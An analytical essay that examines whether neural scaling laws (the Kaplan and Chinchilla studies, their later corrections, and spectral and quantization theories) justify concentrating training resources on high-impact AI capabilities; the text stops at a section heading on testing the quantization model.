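# What neural scaling laws show about concentrating resources on high-impact AI capabilities

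## The claim and the terms it depends on

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate the resources used to train a neural network to its performance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines them in terms of performance on broad tasks such as predicting the next word. Researchers have fitted them most often to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by training many models of different sizes and plotting their error against size, data and computation. Scaling laws let developers estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

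A stronger proposition is that, for a fixed budget, concentrating a model's capacity on the abilities or "modes" that matter most makes AI progress faster, and that the power-law shape of the scaling curves shows this. The proposition seems to have no canonical statement, but a handful of related arguments each contain part of it.

The closest statement of the claim is in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on a machine-learning practitioner's blog. The author argues that a model trained on raw web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics. If developers instead curate the text so that it is mostly what they want the model to produce, the features they want lie "closer to the surface", where smaller models can learn them from less data. The author attributes much of what people perceive as AI progress to this, but does not show that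 scaling laws support the claim. In the author's account, clear scaling laws cover only parameters, the size of a dataset drawn from a fixed distribution, and error on held-out text from that same distribution, so they do not cover changes to the mixture of text. The author also warns that much of the essay is "vibes".

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described a related goal for small models, a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* reproduces his description, which is not an interpretation of scaling curves.

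The European Union's AI Act also uses the phrase "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, regardless of their value for further progress (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*).

### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The average over a whole body of text is the aggregate loss, which most scaling plots show on the vertical axis.

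Three resources appear on the horizontal axis. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its capacity, or how much it can store and represent. Training tokens measure the amount of data. Compute is the number of arithmetic steps in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

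A power law is a relation in which multiplying a resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. For compute *C* it has the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where *E* is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of the resource would remove, *A* is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the exponent between about 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide selection of models. Those are small numbers. At 0.15, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. At 0.05, ten times the compute buys 11%, and halving takes about a million times. Some readers therefore take the same plots as bad news: Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats the small exponents in OpenAI's 2020 results as a sign of poor scaling efficiency.

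The quantity on a scaling curve's vertical axis needs as much scrutiny as the slope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many scaling studies predict loss rather than what a model can do. Loss doesn't track difficulty or usefulness very well. For example, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that good models often have lower loss on hard mathematics and code than on random web pages. A proof is fairly predictable to a reader who follows its structure, while a stranger's blog is full of odd word choices and unfamiliar names. If code makes up 5% of the text and a model's loss on code falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the aggregate loss falls by only 0.025, which a developer watching the aggregate curve might not notice.

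### Three meanings of "mode"

The word "mode" can mean a spectral direction, a unit of skill or a measured skill, and an argument for concentrating resources can fail if it switches between these meanings.

The spectral meaning comes from linear algebra. A table of how strongly each pair of features in the data varies together can be broken down into independent directions, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation lies along it. A spectral mode is one of these directions, and in several theories a network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. Other theories posit discrete units of skill, such as a single fact or a small procedure, which a model either has or lacks. Experimenters mostly work with measured skills, such as the score on a coding benchmark or the loss on a collection of mathematical text, and don't observe spectral modes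 or discrete units.

People value measured skills such as coding rather than individual eigenvectors. A proof that a network learns eigenvectors one by one does not show that it learns coding separately from reading instructions, since both skills probably depend on a great many eigenvectors, including many of the same ones.

### Five links

The proposition is really a chain, and it needs every link.

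1. Modes are separable. A model can improve on one without the others moving in step.
2. Developers can steer resources to chosen modes, whether those resources are data, parameters, training compute or the compute spent when the model answers.
3. The gain on the chosen modes is worth more than the loss on everything else.
4. The chosen modes drive further AI progress, so that improving them speeds up what comes next.
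5. All this holds at frontier scale, the training compute of the largest current models, which is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the largest published estimate.

A curve of aggregate loss measured on a fixed mixture of text does not show the effect of concentrating resources, because the mixture never changes. Drawing a conclusion about concentration from the curve requires further assumptions. The most favourable are that each skill's reducible loss follows its own power law in the resources it receives, here with an exponent of 0.1, and that skills neither help nor hinder one another. Under these assumptions, if code's share of the budget rises from 5% to 20% and the difference comes evenly from everything else, the reducible loss on code falls by about 13%, while on the rest it rises by less than 2%. This is the best case for concentration, in which a valuable skill that has so far had a small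 share can be improved with little loss elsewhere.

If two skills split a budget evenly and one is then given 90%, its reducible loss falls by about 6% and the other's rises by about 17%. If their losses started equal, the change is worthwhile only to someone who values the favoured skill roughly three times as much as the other. Because a power law implies diminishing returns to concentration, even on generous assumptions it supports only a fairly limited shift of resources toward neglected skills. Real skills also interact, so if training on prose helps with code, cutting the prose does more harm than this calculation shows.

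Applying the claim at frontier scale raises a separate difficulty, because the trend is towards less data selection as compute budgets grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by how well they matched a set of target tasks and trained models on only the top share. The best share to keep grew roughly as compute to the power 0.25 on one web collection and 0.14 on another. The fits predicted shares of 30% and 10%, respectively, at 10^23 FLOP. If the steeper trend simply continued, developers would keep the whole collection by about 10^25 FLOP, well short of the frontier. I would not rely on an extrapolation that long, and new supplies of well-matched text could change it.

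### What a scaling result can support

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, asks when a scaling study gives a reason to spend a budget differently. The review covers pretraining, search and repeated sampling at inference time, document retrieval, and systems that act through tools. Emadi sorts what a study can establish into four kinds of claim. The last column below applies them to concentration, which Emadi does not discuss.

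| Kind of claim | What it asserts | The version for concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional performance | A specified procedure improves when one resource grows | More code in training lowers loss on code |
| Mechanism | A particular component accounts for the improvement | The code itself did it, and not the extra tokens |
| Tested allocation | One tested way of dividing a budget beats another, on a common objective and with the same costs counted | A concentrated model beats a broad one of equal cost |
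| Frontier | Something about the best achievable performance, including options nobody ran | No broader mixture could do as well |

Experiments alone rarely establish a frontier claim, because such a claim needs a proof or a guarantee that extends beyond the tested systems. The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies fitted loss to model size and data, and Chinchilla's recommendation concerns the split between parameters and tokens. Neither study divided a budget among skills, and supporting the proposition about concentration would require at least a test of such a division.

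Emadi's running example is a team with a question-answering service. The team can either buy a larger model or run its current one many times per question and pick the best answer. A published study reports that repeated sampling scores higher for the same compute. Emadi gives three reasons why this does not settle which option the team should choose. The study may count a question as solved if any one of 100 answers is right, while the team's users see a single answer. It may use the benchmark's answer key while producing answers, which no deployed system has. And it may leave out some of the team's costs, such as training the verifier, the component that picks the answer.

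Changing only how success is counted can reverse a decision. In an invented example of Emadi's, each answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the team has a budget of 12 units per question. With a weaker selector, the budget covers ten answers, and at least one is right 89% of the time. A better selector uses more of the budget, leaving enough for only six answers, and the figure drops to 74%. But when there is a right answer, the weaker selector finds it 65% of the time and the better one 95%. Users therefore get a correct answer 58% of the time with the weaker selector and 70% with the better one.

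The mismatches also appear in published work. Emadi examines a 2025 comparison by Snell and colleagues, which reported needing up to four times less compute at the time of use for equal accuracy. They scored the single returned answer. However, their headline version used the answer key to sort questions by difficulty, and they did not count the compute for the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate that difficulty.

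Concentrating resources can lead to the same errors. A developer who selects training text for its resemblance to a benchmark, and then reports the score on that benchmark, is using a measure that favors the method. A fair comparison also includes the resources used to select the text and any tasks the model got worse at.

### Capability per resource

In the position paper *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone*, three biostatisticians, McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier (2025), defend a view related to the proposition. They want developers to judge training by the performance gained per unit of resource, and to stop when that ratio stays below a threshold. They cite the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose last 0.2 trillion tokens took about 15% of the training compute and improved validation loss by less than 0.01. They also argue that people who adapt a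 finished model to a new purpose should update only the parameters with the largest gradients. A parameter's gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in it, and they assume that a few parameters account for most of the total gradient.

McCoy and colleagues' most striking figure comes from updating only some of the parameters and training on only some of the data. According to their slides, updating 20% of the parameters keeps 80% of the performance, and training on 30% of the data keeps 90%. Multiplying these gives 72% of the performance for 6% of the resources, a twelvefold gain in efficiency.

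The 72% assumes that the two effects are independent. For example, suppose full training would get all 100 questions on a test right, restricting the parameters loses 20 of them, and restricting the data loses 10. If the losses overlap only as much as chance predicts, 72 correct answers remain. If the 10 questions are all among the 20, 80 remain, and if none are, 70 remain. The result could also fall below 70, because a model with few adjustable parameters may need the variety of examples that the data filter removed. The paper does state that the two selections must be "relatively orthogonal", and its appendix refers to "certain independence assumptions".

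The 6% is shakier. It treats cost as the product of parameters updated and data processed. Yet McCoy and colleagues themselves point out that updating fewer parameters does not cut the computation per example in proportion; what it mainly saves is memory. If the computation per example hardly fell, 30% of the data would cost close to 30% of the compute, and the gain would be about 2.4 times. The appendix even describes the product term in its cost formula as often negligible, shortly before a numerical example in which that term dominates. That example, with exponents in place of the round percentages, yields 19% of the performance at 6% of the cost, or about 3.2 times. (Worked out exactly, the exponents give 16% and 2.7.)

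The paper's evidence consists of theory and other people's experiments. It cites work on removing parts of trained models with little damage, on adapting a 7-billion-parameter model in 5 gigabytes of memory instead of 14, and on training image classifiers with 25–50% of a dataset. It reports no experiment that combines the two selections. Its biomedical case study is explicitly hypothetical, although the slides list a biomedical example under "Real-World Impact & Key Results". Some of the illustrative numbers are also inconsistent. In the text, the top tenth of 10,000 parameters holds nearly half of the total gradient, but the appendix's formula gives 98%.

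Even if the paper's numbers were sound, greater efficiency would not necessarily mean faster progress. In its worked example of partial updating, updating 37.5% of the parameters gives the most improvement per unit of resources. This takes half the resources of a full update and delivers about 56% of the improvement, so the resulting model is worse than a fully updated one despite the better rate of return. Progress is faster only if the developer can use the other half of the resources on something with at least as good a return.

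## What the Kaplan and Chinchilla experiments measured

The two best-known scaling studies each produced a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Researchers at OpenAI published the first rule in January 2020, and researchers at DeepMind published a very different one in March 2022. Researchers did not explain most of the difference until 2024. The disagreement is relevant to concentrating resources because dividing a budget between two resources, judged by a single loss, is about the simplest allocation problem a developer could pose.

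### The OpenAI study

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on a single corpus, WebText2. It contains about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each page had earned at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody found it worth reading. The researchers held back 0.66 billion of the tokens for testing.

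Kaplan and colleagues varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the amount of training text from 22 million tokens to the whole corpus. They also varied the network's shape, its context (how much preceding text it sees) and its batch size (how much text it processes before each parameter update). Most runs used contexts of 1,024 tokens, batches of about half a million tokens and 250,000 updates. A full run therefore processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the corpus.

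When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens and *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The first law describes models trained on ample text until further training hardly helps. The second describes a large model trained on limited text and stopped once its test loss no longer falls. The third assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget and an efficient batch size. Using ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and using ten times as much text cuts it by 20%.

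*N* leaves out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the results for networks of different depths then fell on a single line. This choice later turned out to matter a great deal, though it seemed harmless at the time.

Kaplan et al. found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. A network with 6 layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48. The aggregate loss therefore depended heavily on the number of parameters and very little on their arrangement. This is weak evidence about skills, though, since two networks with the same average loss could be good at different things.

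"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" based its allocation rule on the model size that reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. Most of the extra tokens were to go into larger batches, since the number of updates grew only as C^0.03. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

Kaplan and colleagues also saw that their laws could not hold forever. The formulas contain no irreducible loss, so with enough compute the predicted loss falls towards zero, although no reader can predict text perfectly. Two of the laws also contradict each other at large scale. The allocation rule adds text so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this happens at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take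 a factor of ten. Frontier training compute is now nearly 600 times the central estimate.

### The DeepMind study and the compute-optimal split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using larger models and a different training setup. They trained more than 400 models on MassiveText, a mixture of 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% C4 (a filtered web crawl), 10% news, 4% GitHub code and 1% Wikipedia. Every scaling run on MassiveText used these proportions.

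| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, without embeddings | 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, with embeddings |
| Text | WebText2, a single web corpus | MassiveText, six sources in fixed proportions |
| Tokens | Subsets of 22 million to 23 billion, with repeated passes | 5 to 500 billion per run, less than one pass |
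| Learning-rate schedule | Same length for most runs | Matched to the length of each run |
| Mixture of text | Fixed | Fixed |

The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and developers normally lower it during training. On a schedule that lasts 130 billion tokens, a model still has a high learning rate after 20 billion, and its loss at that point is worse than that of a model whose schedule ends there. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore set each schedule to about the length of its training run.

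"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models," the Chinchilla paper, estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. In the first, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens each grew as compute to the power 0.50. In the second, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. On each budget's IsoFLOP curve, which plots loss against model size, loss fell and then rose, because small models lacked capacity and very large ones were trained on too little text. The lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

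The third way was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text.

The best split follows from the formula in a few steps. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who chooses *N* has also chosen D = C / 6N. Substituting this gives

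L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (6N / C)^β

A larger model shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to *N* is zero:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Solving for *N* and *D* gives

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents cross over, so that the growth of the model depends on β, the exponent for data. This makes sense on reflection. If the data penalty shrinks quickly as text is added, a developer needs less additional text and can spend more of a larger budget on parameters.

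Under the OpenAI rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times larger (100^0.73) and train it on 3.5 times as much text. The DeepMind formula gives an exponent of 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, for parameters, so the model grows about 8 times and the text about 12.5 times. Under the first of DeepMind's three estimates, both grow 10 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule directly. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the OpenAI rule gave an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained models of about those sizes, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. At much larger scale, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained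 on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

This comparison is what Emadi calls a tested allocation, with a common objective and roughly equal training compute. It is stronger evidence than most scaling claims have, but it involves only two large runs. The models also differed in their optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and slightly in their proportions of training text.

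The usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study is 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which they argued had made short runs look worse than they were and so biased the rule towards larger models. They also noted that many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that in their own experiments the trend bent as models grew.

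*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to the embedding parameters, which are a tiny share of a large model but can be most of a small one. On the paper's fitted formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings, while a model with 1 billion others has about 47 million. The second model is 1,000 times larger than the first if embeddings are ignored, but about 180 times larger if they are counted. So if the best total size grows steadily with compute, the best size without embeddings appears to grow much faster, at least among small models.

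To check this, Pearce and Song used the DeepMind loss formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the OpenAI size range, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent for model size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, compared with the original 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. In these runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

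Their experiments also count against the schedule explanation. Switching from the OpenAI schedule to the DeepMind one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. The models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, so the result does not rule out an effect at larger scale.

Another reconstruction also suggests that the way parameters were counted affected the exponent. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports training models with the OpenAI batch size and schedule, and leaving the final output layer out of the parameter count. This gave an exponent close to 0.88, which appears in one of the 2020 plots and is even higher than the headline 0.73. That the large exponent can be reproduced this way suggests that it came from the training setup and the parameter count more than from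 anything about language.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers a more theoretical reconciliation, treating the two laws as solutions to the same optimisation problem under different bottlenecks. That may be a useful way to think about scaling, but if uncounted embeddings account for most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50, little conflict remains for the theory to explain.

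### An error in the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the DeepMind study's third estimate did not agree with its other two. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a published plot, reading each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five outliers and refitted the same formula.

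The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The change in β matters most because it raises the exponent for parameters from about 0.46 to 0.51. With 100 times more compute, the optimal model is now about 10.6 times larger and trained on about 9.4 times more text. At Gopher's budget, the recommended size rises from 40 billion parameters to about 72 billion, almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. The implied number of tokens per parameter falls from roughly 70 to about 20, the ratio the DeepMind team had used in practice.

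Two mistakes caused this. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the code averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The same mistake made the paper's confidence interval for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

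The practical advice to grow model and data at about the same rate still holds, because the first two estimates did not depend on the faulty fit. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Anil and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. They cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) as well, who found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, so a developer who concentrates training on valuable text may need a different size of model. The formula itself is not settled. *Skaling* (August 2026) was still comparing a new joint law for size and data with the Chinchilla form.

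Such errors can go unnoticed partly because, at a fixed compute budget, loss changes little when model size is near the best value. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. At 10^21 FLOP, the model sizes given by the two rules differed by a factor of 1.6, which makes little difference to the compute needed. At 100 times that budget, exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 would put them a factor of 4.7 apart, so a slightly wrong exponent does much more harm when people extrapolate than within the range they measured.

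These results are discouraging for dividing a budget among skills. The DeepMind formula has five constants and predicts one outcome, yet a capable team with over 400 runs still got some of the constants wrong. A formula for ten skills, with one exponent for each skill and one interaction for each pair, would have 55 constants before counting the scale factors. A developer might be able to skip the formula and compare a few mixtures at a modest scale, but would then have to extrapolate the results to a large model.

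### How steep the diminishing returns are

The millionfold increase in compute needed to halve the loss comes from the third OpenAI law, since 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20. The corresponding increases are about 1,500-fold for text and 9,100-fold for parameters.

The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this in his essay for Forethought. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, text as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Ord remarks that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this fast. In his view, better algorithms do not change this, because they reduce the resources needed by a constant factor and leave the exponent the same. He therefore considers the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He does not conclude that the AI companies were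 foolish to follow them, since they had a great deal of room to spend more and the value of a better model may rise much faster than its accuracy.

The arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends heavily on using the total loss. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the irreducible loss of 1.82. Halving the part above 1.82 takes only about 50 times more compute. The loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.057 in one of the OpenAI fits and 0.178 in the DeepMind fit. Pearce and Song attribute a good part of this gap to the fact that only the DeepMind fit subtracts the irreducible loss.

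Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty with a thought experiment. If someone appended a random string to every text, no model could predict the string, so every loss would rise by a constant even though no model had become worse. The distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and even a small reduction in that distance might mean a large improvement in quality.

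Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla shows roughly how much the choice of measure matters. The corrected formula predicts losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Between the two, Ord's measure of accuracy rises by 1.3% and the loss above the floor falls by 14%, while the MMLU score rose by 7.6 percentage points. The DeepMind loss curve bends on logarithmic axes, as a power law on top of a constant floor would. The bend alone is therefore not enough to establish Ord's inference that the returns are even worse than a power law.

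Halving the remaining loss still takes fifty times the compute, which is a lot. A proponent of concentration might argue that developers should therefore use their compute to improve specific abilities instead of average loss. That would be reasonable if those abilities improved with less compute, which can't be seen from average loss.

### The closest either study came to separate skills

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2 but also tested them on English Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web. On each of these, the loss fell as a power law in model size, with almost the same exponent as on WebText2, and differed from the WebText2 loss by a nearly constant amount. A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2, with no visible effect from the depth of the network or the length of training.

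If anything, this result counts against separable modes. If Wikipedia and fiction were distinct modes with their own scaling behaviour, we might expect their exponents to differ. But the test texts were all fairly ordinary prose, and the training text never changed. Two abilities that improve together under one training mixture can improve at different rates under another, and the experiment could not have detected that.

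A small experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing concentration. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on contexts of just 8 tokens and compared them with their usual models, which were trained on contexts of 1,024. Even modestly sized short-context models predicted the first few tokens of a text better than the largest usual models did. The paper's explanation is that a short-context model can devote all its capacity to those tokens. But it is also trained far more on them, because the first eight positions make up all the predictions in a short context and under 1% of those in a long one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether capacity or the extra training was responsible.

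Narrowing the task therefore let a smaller model outperform a larger one on that task. The limitation was extreme, because a model that sees 8 tokens cannot follow a paragraph. Predicting the first words of a text is also an odd thing to call a skill, and the comparison did not hold the training budget equal. The result shows that specialisation is possible, but has little bearing on whether it is a good use of compute.

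In the DeepMind study, Hoffmann and colleagues measured something closer to a valuable skill when they repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on GitHub code alone. They also repeated it on C4 alone, using four compute budgets for each dataset. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. The code figure is within the range of 0.46 to 0.53 that they reported for the same method on the full mixture, so there is no good reason to think that a developer training a model purely on code should divide the compute budget between model size and training data much differently.

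The exponents describe how model size and the amount of training text should grow with compute. They don't show how much code to put in a general model, because they would be the same whether code helped with prose, harmed it or had no effect on it.

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the same on two and lower on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It scored 90.9% in international law, compared with Gopher's 77.7%, but 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%. On separate collections of text, the improvement in prediction ranged from about 3% on a set of mathematics problems to 16% on old books, though Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included some of the test passages.

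The mathematics and logic results don't show a clear pattern. High school mathematics and abstract algebra improved, and a drop of five points on a single short exam could easily be noise. The breakdown does show that changing the split between model size and training text can affect skills by quite different amounts, even when no one is targeting a particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of something similar. They compared the smooth fall in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the technologies behind it.

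Apart from the models with 8-token contexts, these studies tested how to allocate resources between model size and data, not between one skill and another. Hoffmann and colleagues had much of what they would have needed to compare skills: a mixture with 4% code, a corpus that was entirely code, and a method for comparing models at equal compute. But they didn't train on any proportion of code between 4% and 100%.

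## Theories that split the loss curve into separate modes

Two families of theory try to split the average loss that the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves plot, one into spectral modes and the other into discrete skills. Both can produce a power law, and in both the network learns its modes in a definite order. This matters for concentrating resources because a developer who wants the network to learn a rare mode sooner has to change that order, usually to the detriment of something else.

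### Spectral theories

Spectral theories mostly describe models much simpler than language models. In a random-feature model, each input passes through a fixed set of randomly drawn functions, and training adjusts only the weights on their outputs. This reduces learning to linear regression, which theorists can analyse exactly. The analysis centres on the kernel, a table of how similar the functions' outputs are for each pair of inputs. Training reduces the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors separately.

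Two numbers describe each mode. The eigenvalue, λ_k, determines how easily the model learns it. The energy, c_k, is the error that would disappear if the model learned it perfectly. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, write the remaining error as

Σ c_k · (μ / (λ_k + μ))²

where μ is a threshold that falls as the model grows. If μ is 0.1, a mode with an eigenvalue of 1 keeps less than 1% of its error, while a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 83%. If a larger model lowers μ to 0.001, the second mode also drops below 1%.

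*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that did much to establish this picture. Bordelon and colleagues showed in 2020 that more data lets a kernel model learn from modes with smaller eigenvalues. Bahri and colleagues argued in 2024 that limited model size similarly cuts off the tail of modes with small eigenvalues, and that the modes beyond the cutoff account for the remaining error. If a mode's energy falls as a power of its rank, and the cutoff rank grows as a power of model size, the loss follows a power law.

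Unlike random-feature models, real networks learn their features, which changes the kernel during training. To measure this process in transformers, Nikolaou and colleagues used the empirical neural tangent kernel, in which two inputs count as similar if a parameter change affects the model's outputs on both in similar ways. Computing this kernel for a large model is infeasible, so they derived a summary number, the spectral position, which they could get from the gradients of individual examples. This required less than twice the usual compute and memory.

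Spectral position is a weighted average of a kernel's eigenvalues, each taken as a share of their total. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the current error signal that lies along its direction. Suppose a kernel has three eigenvalues that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the total. While all the error lies along the first direction, the spectral position is 0.7. Once the model has learned that direction and the remaining error is split evenly between the other two, the spectral position is 0.15.

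Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of several sizes on SimpleStories, a text dataset, and on predicting the next pixel in small images. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, but it levelled off early in the smaller models and kept falling in the larger ones. They also retrained only the last layer of some networks, with the other layers frozen. Spectral position fell lower when the frozen features had been trained than when they were random, at every size and on both datasets. This suggests that learned features help a model learn the weaker directions.

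This is decent evidence that small transformers learn in roughly the order that spectral theories predict. It is much weaker evidence about concentrating resources on particular capabilities. Spectral position is an average over all directions, so it can't show whether the weak ones relate to mathematics or to celebrity news. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether spectral modes correspond to levels of meaning, and they did not test whether changing the spectrum changes the loss. Feature learning also makes it harder to divide a budget among spectral modes, because the modes change as the model trains.

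### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that predicting text requires many all-or-nothing skills, which they call quanta. They assume that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and that how often predictions depend on each quantum follows a power law.

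The scaling law follows in a few lines. Rank the skills from most to least common, and let the k-th matter for a share p_k of all predictions:

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

Here ζ(1+α) is just the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each prediction depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the prediction by the same amount, *b*, whichever skill it is. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays *b* on every prediction that needs a later one. Its reducible loss is

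b · Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ (b / ζ(1+α)) · ∫_n^∞ k^(−(1+α)) dk = b / (α · ζ(1+α)) · n^(−α)

The remaining loss therefore falls as n^(−α). With α = 0.5, a model that has learned the 100 most common skills still fails on about 7.6% of predictions, and one that has learned the 10,000 most common fails on about 0.8%. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the average loss declines smoothly.

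To turn this into a law about resources, Michaud and colleagues work out how many skills a model can learn with a given amount of each resource. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, *n*, is proportional to model size *N*, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a model must see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. In a dataset of size *D*, the rarest skill that meets this minimum has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

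The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent. The two best-known studies don't fit this well. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, a parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. (The faulty original fit comes closer, with 0.28 against a predicted 0.25.) The mismatch may arise because Michaud and colleagues' model assumes, as a simplification they acknowledge, that parameters and data limit the number of skills independently. Real networks can trade one for the other, and larger ones learn more from the same data.

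### Testing the quantization model

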